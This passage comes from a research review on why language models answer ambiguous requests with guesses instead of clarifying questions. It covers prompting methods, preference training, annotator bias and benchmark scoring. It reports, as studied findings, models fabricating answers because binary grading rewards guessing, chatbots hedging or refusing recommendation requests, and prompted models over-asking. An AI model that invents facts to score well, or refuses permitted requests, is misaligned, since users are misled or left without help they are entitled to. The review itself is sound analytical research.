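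GPT-5 nano's labels are not reliable enough for rates this small. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to clear questions as containing an answer, and none as containing a refusal or a clarifying question. It should therefore have marked 99.5% as "only answered" under its instructions, but it marked 93.4%. That six-point gap is larger than any clarification rate in the table. It is also unclear which Claude models were tested, since the text lists version 3.5 and part of the appendix lists version 4.5. Either way, none of the ten models is current.

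Models and people also tend to notice different kinds of ambiguity. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 classify the explanations models gave when they correctly flagged a question as ambiguous, and compared the results with human classifications. The models pointed too often to names shared by several people or things and too rarely to scope. An example of ambiguous scope is "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", whose answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

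### Prompting for a judgement first

If a model's judgement is worth something, a program can obtain it before the answer and act on it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, tried this with two early OpenAI models in three steps:

1. The prompt shows five example questions, each marked as ambiguous or not, then the user's question and the unfinished line "This question is ambiguous:". The probability that the model continues with "True" serves as the score.
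2. If the score is low, the model answers. If it is high, a second prompt starts the model's reply with a statement that it needs to ask a clarifying question, and the model completes it.
3. The user replies, and the model answers with the whole exchange in view.

The test used 200 pairs of trivia questions. In each pair, the researchers made one version ambiguous by removing a detail, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A language model that could see the full question played the user.

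The main model scored 34% when it answered directly. Instructing it to ask for clarification if the question was ambiguous raised the score only to 37.5%, because it still rarely asked. It scored 48% when forced to ask every time and 54% with *CLAM*. The model could evidently separate most ambiguous questions from clear ones when that was its only task, but it made little use of this ability when given the instruction alone.

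These scores include a penalty for over-asking. A correct answer to a clear question counts for 0.8 instead of 1 if the model asked something first. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.8 is arbitrary, and without the penalty *CLAM* beats always asking by only 54.75% to 53.5%. Nearly all of its advantage therefore comes from asking fewer unnecessary questions. Judging from the scores at different penalties, it seems to have asked needlessly about roughly one in fifteen of the clear questions it answered correctly.

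Preference training probably did not create the habit of guessing. The researchers describe one model in this experiment as having only pretraining, and the other as also having supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. Neither description includes preference training, yet both models almost never asked for clarification by default. Kuhn and colleagues conjecture that the training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions, but they did not test this.

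Ambiguity is much easier to judge in Kuhn and colleagues' trivia questions than in AmbigQA's, because anyone can see that "she" needs a name. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that shows in the wording from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. Kuhn and colleagues avoided AmbigQA because it requires more factual knowledge, so their success is compatible with the weak judgements that Su and Cardie found. The kind of ambiguity also affects what an assistant can ask. Faced with "she", it can only ask who is meant, but with information about two weddings, it can name both and let the user choose.

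Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, combined the judgement and the reply in a single prompt. They compared three versions. The standard prompt asks for a reply. The "proactive" prompt lists the possible actions, here answering or asking, and has the model choose one before replying. The third, ProCoT, has the model first write out an analysis of whether the question is ambiguous, then choose, then reply. In symbols, the model generates

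p(*t*, *a*, *r* | *D*, *C*, *A*),

where *t* is the written analysis, *a* the chosen action and *r* the reply, given the background document *D*, the conversation *C* and the permitted actions *A*. The proactive prompt leaves out *t*, and the standard prompt leaves out *t*, *a* and *A*.

With the standard prompt, human raters scored ChatGPT's replies zero for helpfulness in clearing up the ambiguity. On general questions about a text, the proactive prompt raised the score to 18 out of 100 and ProCoT raised it to 32, or 46 with one worked example. ChatGPT's decisions about when to ask improved far less, with F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) rising from 22 with the proactive prompt to 24 with ProCoT and 28 with the example. Writing out an analysis apparently helped ChatGPT ask a better question much more than it helped it recognise when to ask.

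On finance questions, ProCoT scored 28 on deciding whether to ask, while a smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 87. Deng and colleagues examined 100 of ChatGPT's failed clarifying questions from each dataset. In finance, 30% asked about the wrong aspect and 23% were too vague, compared with 21% and 16% for the general questions. ChatGPT probably lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was missing, which more careful prompting can't supply.

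### Measuring the spread of possible intentions

A yes-or-no judgement of ambiguity doesn't show how likely each reading is. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does. A model can also be unsure of its answer because it doesn't know a fact, even when the request is clear. Asking helps only if the model is unsure what the user wants and could answer correctly once the user clarified.

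Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, tries to isolate uncertainty about the user. The model first writes the clarifying question it would ask. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness. A second, smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The spread across the groups is their entropy,

*H* = −Σ P(*c*) log₂ P(*c*),

where P(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. If all ten answers agree, *H* is zero and there is nothing to ask. For the question of how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, one illustration puts 80% of the simulated users on awards won and 20% on nominations, so *H* is 0.72. For translating "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% meant the back of a car and 40% a large box, which gives 0.97. An assistant with only one question to spend should therefore ask about the trunk.

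The share of the largest group serves as an estimate of *p*, the chance that the likeliest reading is right. At the break-even point of 0.8 from the football example, asking would be better than guessing for the trunk, and the two would be about equally good for the Grammy Awards. The estimate depends on how well the model imitates users. If a model has never encountered one of the readings, none of its simulated users will ask for it.

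Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM by letting each method clarify a fixed share of inputs and measuring how much of the total possible gain it captured. They supplied good clarifying questions and replies, so the test isolates the choice of when to ask. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarifying the 10% of questions that INTENT-SIM ranked highest captured 17% of the gain, compared with 10% for random choice. In accuracy, that comes to less than one percentage point. Measuring the spread of the model's own answers, without simulating a user, also captured 17%.

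INTENT-SIM was the best method for identifying inputs that clarification would help in four of six combinations of task and model. But on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best score was 0.63, and it scored 0.50 with the smaller Llama 2 model on AmbigQA. In the abstract of their 2023 version, Zhang and Choi claimed that it doubled the gain from choosing inputs at random when the system could ask about only 10% of them. That held in only one of the six combinations, and the 2025 abstract omits the claim.

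The same experiments show that the most likely reading is often good enough. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions by 18 points when every reading counted equally, but by only 10 when the readings reflected what people had probably meant. In the second case, GPT-3 still got 38% wrong after clarification, and asking more about the user's intention would not have fixed those errors.

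### Training on the ambiguity a model can detect

Prompting and sampling add steps to every request. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, instead tried to train the model to judge when a request is ambiguous. They argue that human labels are a poor guide for this because a model that has information about only one "national championship" can't detect an ambiguity that a sports fan would see immediately. Their method, APA, trains the model to ask only about ambiguity it can detect itself.

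First, the model tries to answer AmbigQA's training questions, and the researchers set aside those it handles correctly. Next, for each of the rest, it writes a more specific version. "How many pages in a brave new world?" becomes a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The researchers compute the model's average uncertainty over the words of each version and take the difference:

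information gain = *H*(original question) − *H*(specific version).

If the gain exceeds a threshold, the method treats the original question as ambiguous, regardless of how human annotators labeled it. The model then compares the two versions of the question and writes a clarifying question, such as which edition the user is interested in. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to ask for clarification on these ambiguous questions and to keep answering an equal number of questions it had answered correctly.

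On trivia questions that GPT-4o had made ambiguous, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way scored 76 out of 100 at detecting ambiguity. Training on all of AmbigQA's human labels, more than three times as many examples, gave a score of 71. Of the training methods compared, APA also did the least damage to performance on clear questions that the models had previously answered correctly. Prompting the models to watch for ambiguity, without training them, biased them strongly towards asking, and their scores on clear questions fell in 13 of 15 tests.

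Kim and colleagues also tested the idea behind the method by training the same model on equal numbers of questions that annotators had labelled ambiguous, chosen in different ways, and the results support it. On questions whose answers depend on the place, the detection score was lowest, at 35, when the training questions were those with the smallest information gain. It was 39 with random choice, 41 with the largest gain and 43 with APA. Rewarding a model for asking where it perceives no ambiguity seems to make training less effective at teaching it to detect ambiguity, although the differences are small.

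It is less clear what the formula measures. It compares how predictable the words of two questions are, and words in a longer, more detailed question tend to be more predictable even when the detail doesn't resolve any ambiguity. The detection scores also don't depend on whether the clarifying question is useful. One version of APA that used stock requests for clarification generally scored higher than the version trained to name the source of the ambiguity.

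### What people ask about, and what reasoning adds

All these methods treat a detected ambiguity as a reason to ask, but people often don't ask. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues from a Minecraft building game, in which an architect who can see the target structure gives instructions to a builder who places the blocks. Expert annotators had marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, 24 of them to parts of the conversation and 16 to objects in the game, such as "the red end".

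The researchers found only one clarifying question anywhere near such a phrase. People asked 182 clarifying questions in all, about 5% of the 3,343 utterances, but mostly about details of the task that the architect had left out, such as "what color blocks?" or, after an instruction to place two orange ones, "how should they be oriented". (The paper gives 3.1%, apparently by dividing by the number of building actions.) They asked for confirmation more often, 218 times, typically by building something and then checking with "like that?"

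Guessing makes sense in this game because the architect is watching and rarely misses a wrong guess, and a misplaced block is easy to remove, so *r* in the earlier calculation is small. But when one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead without asking and later had to do extensive rework. A language model given the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks.

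Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more questions than people do about unclear references and fewer about unclear tasks. The evidence for the first claim is the 16 phrases about objects. People asked about none of them, while a single coder judged that the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question about five. But the builder prompt told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, and the human players were not told to do this. For the claim about unclear tasks, the paper gives examples but no separate count, and in several of the examples the model asks much the same thing as the person did.

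The study also tested whether step-by-step reasoning leads to more questions. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions, none of them relevant to the 16 phrases. It asked 303 when "Think step by step" was added, one of them relevant, and 327 when given a worked example of such thinking, three of them relevant. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model trained to reason before replying, asked 354 questions, three of them relevant.

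The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning makes models ask more. They count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models too, but these are ordinary chat models, and the smaller one asked only 278 questions, about the same as Llama 2 without any prompting to think. The worked example is also a doubtful test, because its reasoning ends with a clarifying question about which of three blue blocks to build on, and Llama 2 may have copied that question. The cleanest comparison is the bare instruction to think step by step, which increased the number of questions by 27, or about 10%, and the number of relevant questions about the 16 phrases by one.

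## How preference training can reward the immediate answer

GPT-4.1 can detect some ambiguity, yet it nearly always answers anyway. One suspected cause is preference training, and in particular its reliance on single-turn labels. The suspected mechanism has four steps:

1. An annotator reads an ambiguous request and two candidate replies, a guess and a clarifying question.
2. The guess looks finished and the question looks like a delay, so the annotator ranks the guess higher.
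3. Over many comparisons, the labels come to favour replies without questions.
4. Training on those labels makes the model guess more often, even on requests where a question would have served the user better.

The first step only describes how developers usually collect labels. The other three are claims about what annotators and models do, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

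### How a small preference can become a habit

RLHF rewards replies that score well and penalises the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify annotators' biases despite this penalty, and the standard formulas show by how much.

The reward model gives each reply a score *R*. It predicts that annotators will prefer the guess with probability

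P(guess preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*guess − *R*question)).

If annotators choose the guess 70% of the time, the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For the assistant that best balances high scores against staying close to its starting point, the odds of asking instead of guessing are

odds after training = odds before × e^((*R*question − *R*guess)/β),

where β sets the penalty for drifting. With β = 1, the odds of asking fall to three-sevenths of what they were. With β = 0.1, a common choice in DPO, they fall by a factor of about 4,800. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so 4,800 is a theoretical limit. But a 70–30 split among annotators could in principle remove nearly all the questions.

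Annotators could produce that split without disliking questions. Suppose ten of them read the football request and seven take it to mean soccer. Each compares "Cristiano Ronaldo" with a clarifying question, and prefers the question only if the guess is wrong on their own reading. The guess wins by seven votes to three. But using the earlier values for user effort (0.5 for repairing a wrong guess and 0.1 for answering a question), guessing requires 1.5 in total from the ten people and asking requires 1.0. Asking is better overall but loses the vote because each vote counts equally, whether the preferred response saves that person a little effort or a lot.

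These annotators would vote the same way even if they saw the rest of the conversation, because the soccer fans would still rather skip the question. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their double-turn preferences by checking which reply eventually suits the full range of annotators' interpretations.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, express the mismatch as two different goals. Slightly simplified, a chatbot should choose its replies to maximise

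E[*U*(what the user wants, the whole conversation)],

but RLHF trains it to maximise

E_lab[*U*(what the user wants, the next reply)].

*U* is again the value to the user. The second line has the next reply in place of the conversation, and "lab" indicates annotators in place of users. An annotator has to guess what a stranger wanted from a one-line request, and may guess wrong.

Herlihy and colleagues suggest that annotators may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even when the answer is wrong or long-winded. They also suspect that training requests are clearer than real ones, which would give the model few chances to learn when asking is better. They call both ideas conjecture. In their conclusion, they go further and claim to explain how the problem stems from annotation, but they did not examine any preference labels or train a model on them.

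### Do annotators mark questions down?

The instructions given to annotators may already favour answers over clarifying questions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) prints the guidelines for one set of human comparisons. Under these, annotators should record a significant preference for a reply that follows all the instructions over one that does not. An annotator who takes this literally has to mark down "Do you mean soccer or American football?" because it doesn't name a player. Another rule favours the shorter reply when the two are otherwise tied, but this would help the question only if the annotator had already decided that not answering was acceptable.

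*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the replies they compare, includes one suggestive pair. The user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. In one reply, the assistant asks whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. In the other, the assistant says that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, and adds an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The second reply was preferred, but this is a single pair, and the first reply was only partly a question, since it also offered two flavourings.

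In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues looked for questions in UltraFeedback, a public set of preference labels often used for DPO. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones, a difference far too large to be chance. If questions appear independently in the two replies of a pair, then when only one reply contains a question, it is the rejected one about 58% of the time.

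So the third step holds for this dataset, since its labels tend to favor replies without questions. But this doesn't show that they do so because questions look unfinished. The search counted every question, including follow-ups and presumably offers of further help and dialogue in stories. The replies also came from models of varying quality, and weaker models may ask more questions but lose for other reasons. A language model supplied the labels, so they are not evidence about human annotators.

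Language models now do much of the judging, so their preferences matter too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges. When one of two answers had been cut short, the judges chose the complete one 88–100% of the time. A preference for length doesn't fully explain this, because when one answer had been padded, three judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter, and GPT-4o was about neutral. The judges were right to reject truncated answers, and this preference would penalize clarifying questions only if judges treat them as incomplete answers.

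A developer can instruct raters not to favour guesses. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reprints the instructions for a model judge from Chatbot Arena, a project that ranks assistants by comparing their replies. Under these instructions, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on assumptions when a request has more than one interpretation. A judge that followed this rule would prefer a clarifying question to a guess, even after seeing only one reply from each assistant. Whether single-turn labels favour guesses therefore depends heavily on what the guidelines count as helpful.

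Reward models could add their own bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models have problems with overconfidence, the styles of particular models and the order of answers. A reward model that favours confident text might well score a guess above a question. The paper also reports that a simple correction after training, using few labelled examples, could reduce some biases. A penalty on questions might be fixable in the same way, but researchers would first have to measure it.

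This would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could take a few thousand requests, some ambiguous and some clear, pair each with a guess and a sensible clarifying question, and record which reply human annotators and reward models preferred. Results of this kind from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so the second step, on which the whole explanation depends, is still mostly conjecture.

### Judgements from people who stay for the answer

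There is better evidence that people like clarifying questions when they take part in the conversation. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, researchers at Google used prompts and reinforcement learning to turn Gemini 2.5 Flash into an assistant that seeks context. They had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with both the new assistant and the original, for at least three minutes each. The order was random, and participants weren't told which assistant was which. They preferred the one that sought context for its helpfulness, its efficiency and how well it tailored its answers to them.

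But those participants didn't have to wait for an answer, because the new assistant showed its best answer so far in a column next to the conversation. The original assistant used a single column, so the layout may account for part of the preference. An annotator comparing a question alone with a full answer also faces a different choice. In an earlier study in the same paper, people did have to wait, because the assistant was instructed to ask at least four questions before answering. They valued the questions too, but the study interviewed only ten people.

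*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on ordinary decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a dinner for friends. Half of the 180 participants received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions. Those who answered questions were more satisfied, felt better understood and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group.

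Some of that gap reflects better recommendations, since people who answered questions got options based on the preferences they had just stated, while the other group got options picked at random. But Zheng and colleagues had planted mistakes in two of each participant's three recommendations, and people who had answered questions accepted more of those too, 52% compared with 39%. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

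In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock installed within a week. Someone who said they would install it themselves could be recommended a lock that suited self-installation but took two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the mistake involved something they had been asked about, and 43% when it involved something else. Being asked about a requirement apparently made people less likely to check whether the recommendation met it.

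Both studies fit the idea that single-turn labels miss some of a question's value. Neither measures how much, because that would require the same people to judge the first reply by itself and then judge again at the end of the conversation. The smart lock experiment also suggests that labels collected later in the conversation may be unreliable, because people who have been asked a question may approve of a wrong answer.

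### Training a model in stages and counting its questions

*Grounding Gaps* tested the fourth step, from labels to behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues first compared a finished model with people. They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point, with an instruction such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and generated messages. Its F1 score for clarifying questions was 0.85 on a test sample.

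The table gives the percentage of turns containing each kind of question.

| Conversations | Clarifying, people | Clarifying, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05 | 0.0 | 27.87 | 10.78 |
| English lessons | 3.77 | 0.57 | 12.04 | 11.56 |
| Persuasion | 0.28 | 0.0 | 8.18 | 1.66 |

GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in two of the three collections. In the persuasion collection, people hardly asked any either. The paper's headline figure is that the model was 77.5% less likely than people to use "grounding acts", but these include follow-ups and acknowledgements as well as clarifying questions. Acknowledgements are messages such as "I see" that only signal understanding, and a chat assistant rarely has a reason to send them.

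Few of the model's omissions involved ambiguity. The researchers examined 160 turns in which a person used one of these acts and the model did not, and could classify 132 of them. In 58, the person acknowledged something to show empathy. Only ten contained clarifying questions that resolved an ambiguity, and another twelve checked that the supporter had understood. The conversations are therefore a rather indirect test of how an assistant handles a request like the football one.

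After comparing OpenAI's models, Shaikh and colleagues suspected that newer training methods led to fewer follow-up questions. In emotional support conversations, a GPT-3.5 model trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions on 29% of turns, about as often as people did, while ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked them on 11% and 12%. But the older model asked almost no clarifying questions, and fewer than GPT-4 did. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to explain these differences, so the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, themselves.

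They started with three passes of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large set of generated conversations, and saved the model at ten points along the way. They then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, again saving ten versions. Each version wrote the supporter's turns in the emotional-support conversations. The main measure was whether the model asked on the same turns as the human supporter, expressed as Cohen's kappa:

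κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The paper multiplies κ by 100, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. A model that asked on every turn would have a very high clarification rate but a κ of 0.

Supervised fine-tuning showed no trend. During DPO, agreement declined as training went on, with a correlation between training steps and κ of −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgements. These correlations show how steady the decline was, but not how large. The ten versions come from a single training run, so another run might look different.

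The researchers ran a similar comparison on the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had created to study different training methods. Some were trained with DPO and others with PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. Their training data included real human feedback, which UltraFeedback lacks. This table shows the results for the emotional-support conversations.

| Model | Turns with a clarifying question (%) | Agreement on clarifying questions (κ) | Turns with a follow-up (%) |
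|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned + DPO | 0.93 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 3.01 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned + DPO | 2.11 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned + PPO | 2.58 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes grounding, and the falling agreement supports this. But Mistral's clarification rate rose after DPO, from 0.47% to 0.93% of turns. If the labels had simply taught the model to guess, the rate should have fallen.

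These percentages represent very few questions. A hundred conversations with 11 supporter turns each make 1,100 turns, so Mistral went from about five clarifying questions to about ten. The κ values imply that about two of these fell on turns where the person had also asked one, both before and after DPO. The roughly five added questions fell on other turns, which is enough to lower κ. The margins of error on the two κ values, 16 and 13 points, are larger than the values.

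The choice of starting point also inflates the fine-tuned model's score. Shaikh and colleagues began DPO from whichever of the ten fine-tuned versions had the highest agreement. That version's score was probably high partly by luck, so the versions trained from it would tend to score lower even if DPO had no effect. This affects the before-and-after comparison in the table more than the trend across the DPO versions.

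In the Llama models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of clarifying questions the most, from 3.01% to 2.24%. DPO lowered it only slightly further, and PPO raised it. The paper reports that PPO reduced the rate of grounding acts by 7.0% on average, an average that combines falls of 20% for follow-ups and 16% for acknowledgements with a 15% rise for clarifying questions. But agreement between the model's clarifying questions and a person's dropped by more than half after both DPO and PPO, with about two or three questions coinciding instead of four or five.

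In emotional-support conversations, Llama asked clarifying questions before any fine-tuning about as often as the human supporters, who asked them on 3.05% of turns. The purely pretrained model in the *CLAM* experiment almost never asked about ambiguous trivia. The difference may come from the text each model had to continue. The support conversations already contained people asking each other questions, while a trivia question looks like something an answer should follow.

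The results for follow-up questions fit the suspected mechanism better. Follow-up questions became about a fifth to a quarter less frequent after preference training in all three comparisons. For Mistral, the drop is about 45 questions, which is more reliable than a difference of five or ten, though the margins of error still overlap. The drop is also far smaller than the theory allows. If UltraFeedback's labels reject a reply with a question 58% of the time, the earlier formula with β = 0.1 allows a thirtyfold cut in the odds of asking. Evidently, either training stopped well short of that limit or the labels penalised questions mostly in other kinds of conversation.

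The experiments show that preference training can reduce follow-up questions and suggest that it can make clarifying questions less well placed. They don't show that it makes clarifying questions rarer. Supervised fine-tuning is at least as plausible a cause of the low rate, since only 11.83% of UltraChat's conversations contain any question from the assistant. Su and Cardie found that newer models also tend to answer directly, but they tested only finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the habit.

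### More questions in the wrong places

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-3.5 with a prompt. They instructed it to ask clarifying questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, ask follow-ups, acknowledge what the person said, and not overdo any of these. The clarification rate in emotional support rose from zero to 1.16% of turns. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42%, about one and a half times the human rate, despite the warning about overuse.

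Agreement on clarifying questions fell from 0 to −1.65, which the researchers describe as significantly worse than chance. The formula gives −1.65 when none of the model's dozen or so questions falls on a turn where the person asked one. Random placement would have produced less than one match on average, so the prompted model did hardly worse than a model asking at random.

The prompt worked better for follow-up questions than the paper's verdict of minimal improvement suggests. Agreement rose from 12 to 26, the highest of any model tested on these conversations. For comparison, the researchers paid pairs of therapists or counsellors to independently write the next message for 50 conversations. Their agreement was 36 on follow-up questions and 48 on clarifying questions, though the second figure is based on only four clarifying questions. Even trained people often disagree about when to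 ask, so a model that asks at a different moment from the original supporter hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Recommendation chatbots and the value of waiting

Herlihy and colleagues studied requests for recommendations, where a missing detail easily spoils the answer. They describe three ways chatbots fail on them: making a wrong assumption, hedging with a long reply that covers many possibilities, and refusing to answer. If a user asks "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?", a chatbot could reply "Yes, it is!" or list everything a dress code might involve. A short question about the clothes and the dress code would be more useful than either.

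To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers had a language model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They report that more than 23% of the requests lacked essential information, as in "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car," though the paper's conclusion gives the share as over 25%. Nobody has checked the classifier against human judgements on these requests.

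GPT-4 answered directly far more often than it hedged or asked questions, however much information was missing, though it hedged and asked more often as the requests became vaguer. To test how answering directly affected the quality of recommendations, the researchers wrote film requests in which the user had up to four requirements but revealed only some of them. A language model played the user and disclosed a hidden requirement only if the chatbot asked about it. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met.

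A chatbot that asked a question first scored zero on the first turn because it hadn't recommended anything. On the second turn, it did much better than one that had answered immediately, especially when the opening request revealed at most one requirement. An annotator who saw only the first turn would have had no reason to prefer the question. Judging only the next reply can therefore produce the opposite ranking from judging the whole conversation.

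The test exaggerates the benefit of asking, though, because each conversation ended as soon as the chatbot recommended something, so users couldn't correct a wrong guess. The simulated users also answered every question and never lost patience. But the test understates the benefit in one way, because the users could reveal only their few programmed requirements, so sensible questions about anything else didn't help them.

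The researchers tested two kinds of remedy, neither of which required retraining GPT-4. The first was to change the prompt. Telling GPT-4 to ask itself whether it had enough information made little difference to its replies. A prompt to ask about important factors the user had left out, and otherwise to answer, worked much better. It raised the scores on vague requests, and GPT-4 still answered complete requests directly. But on the vaguest requests, GPT-4 often asked more than three questions at once, which the researchers call irrational for a user to engage with.

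The second remedy uses past conversations to choose a kind of reply, so that the choice takes into account how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. For each past request, the system records the final score that followed from answering, hedging, asking a few questions or asking many. For a new request, it finds the five most similar past requests, averages their scores for each kind of reply, and gives GPT-4 the prompt for the kind with the highest average.

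The learned system beat ordinary GPT-4 at every level of missing information, with the largest margin on the vaguest requests, but it was only slightly better than the simple prompt. Its "past conversations" were also simulated, and the researchers could run every kind of reply on every request to see which scored best. Logs from a real chatbot contain only the reply it gave. If the chatbot rarely asks, the logs contain little information about what would have happened if it had asked a clarifying question.

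## Accuracy scoring and developers' instructions as further causes

Assistants would still have reasons to guess even if preference labels improved. Developers compare models by their benchmark scores and train them on problems with checkable answers, and a clarifying question usually earns no points in either case. Some developers also write instructions for handling unclear requests. OpenAI's guidance is to attempt an answer first in most cases.

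### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards models for making things up. For example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under binary grading its expected score is slightly higher than the 0 given for "I don't know".

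They prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever a model believes about the right answer. The proof is that some reply must be correct, so at least one reply has a positive chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, one model responds "I don't know" and the other guesses and gets 10 right. The model that guesses scores 70 for accuracy and the other scores 60, even though guessing also produced 30 false answers. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the model that guesses.

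Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and software repair. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies from 1 to 10, but the researchers suspect that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about scoring, but the eight benchmarks it names are all among those ten, so it adds little independent support.

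As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The guesser in the example would gain 10 points from its 40 guesses and lose 90, for a total of −20, while the cautious model would keep its 60.

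### From abstaining to asking

Kalai and colleagues list requests for clarification among the replies that binary grading doesn't credit. But their theory is about models that don't know a fact, and it leaves out ambiguity. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They don't count this answer as an error, because they define errors only in relation to the prompt, and the prompt doesn't show which kind of phone the user meant.

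The arithmetic still applies to a benchmark that accepts an answer to only one reading. If seven in ten people who write the football question mean soccer, naming Cristiano Ronaldo earns 0.7 points on average and a clarifying question earns 0. With wrong answers penalised at *t* = 0.75, the guess falls to −0.2, but the question still earns at most 0, the score for "I don't know". The question is more useful to the user than "I don't know" because it leads to an answer a turn later.

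A benchmark would have to supply the user's reply and grade the answer that follows in order to credit a clarifying question. With the earlier penalties of 0.1 for a question and 0.5 for repairing a wrong guess, asking would then be worth 0.9 and guessing 0.85.

One difficulty with blaming benchmarks for the habit is that their designers usually try to write questions with a single right answer, and a model that asks for clarification on a clear maths problem deserves no credit for it. Such a benchmark can discourage useful questions only if a model learns to answer clear problems without asking and then does the same with unclear requests. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues discuss which replies the scoring favours and don't measure how much it affects a model's behaviour. Some tests also credit questions, such as HealthBench, which awards points for seeking missing medical details.

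Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies the same incentive more directly. A program checks the model's final answer against an answer key, or runs the model's code, and gives a reward if the result is correct. In a common version, the model writes several replies to each problem, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to an ambiguous problem, and each reply earns a reward of 1 if it guesses the accepted reading and 0 otherwise. Two replies guess the accepted reading, five guess another reading and one asks a clarifying question. The average reward is 0.25. The two successful guesses are 0.75 above it, and the clarifying question is 0.25 below it, the same as the wrong guesses. Training therefore makes the question less likely, even if it was the most useful reply.

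Checkable answers don't necessarily have this effect. When Dai and colleagues trained a small model to find the product a shopper wanted, they also scored it automatically, but only at the end of a conversation in which it could ask questions. Asking a question could increase the reward because the simulated user could reply before the score was calculated.

Training on checkable answers also can't have started the habit of guessing. The early models that Kuhn and colleagues tested already guessed and, according to the researchers' description, had not been trained this way. At most, this training keeps newer models guessing when they might otherwise have learned to ask.

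### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The 27 October 2025 version has a section on clarifying questions, with worked examples (OpenAI, 2025).

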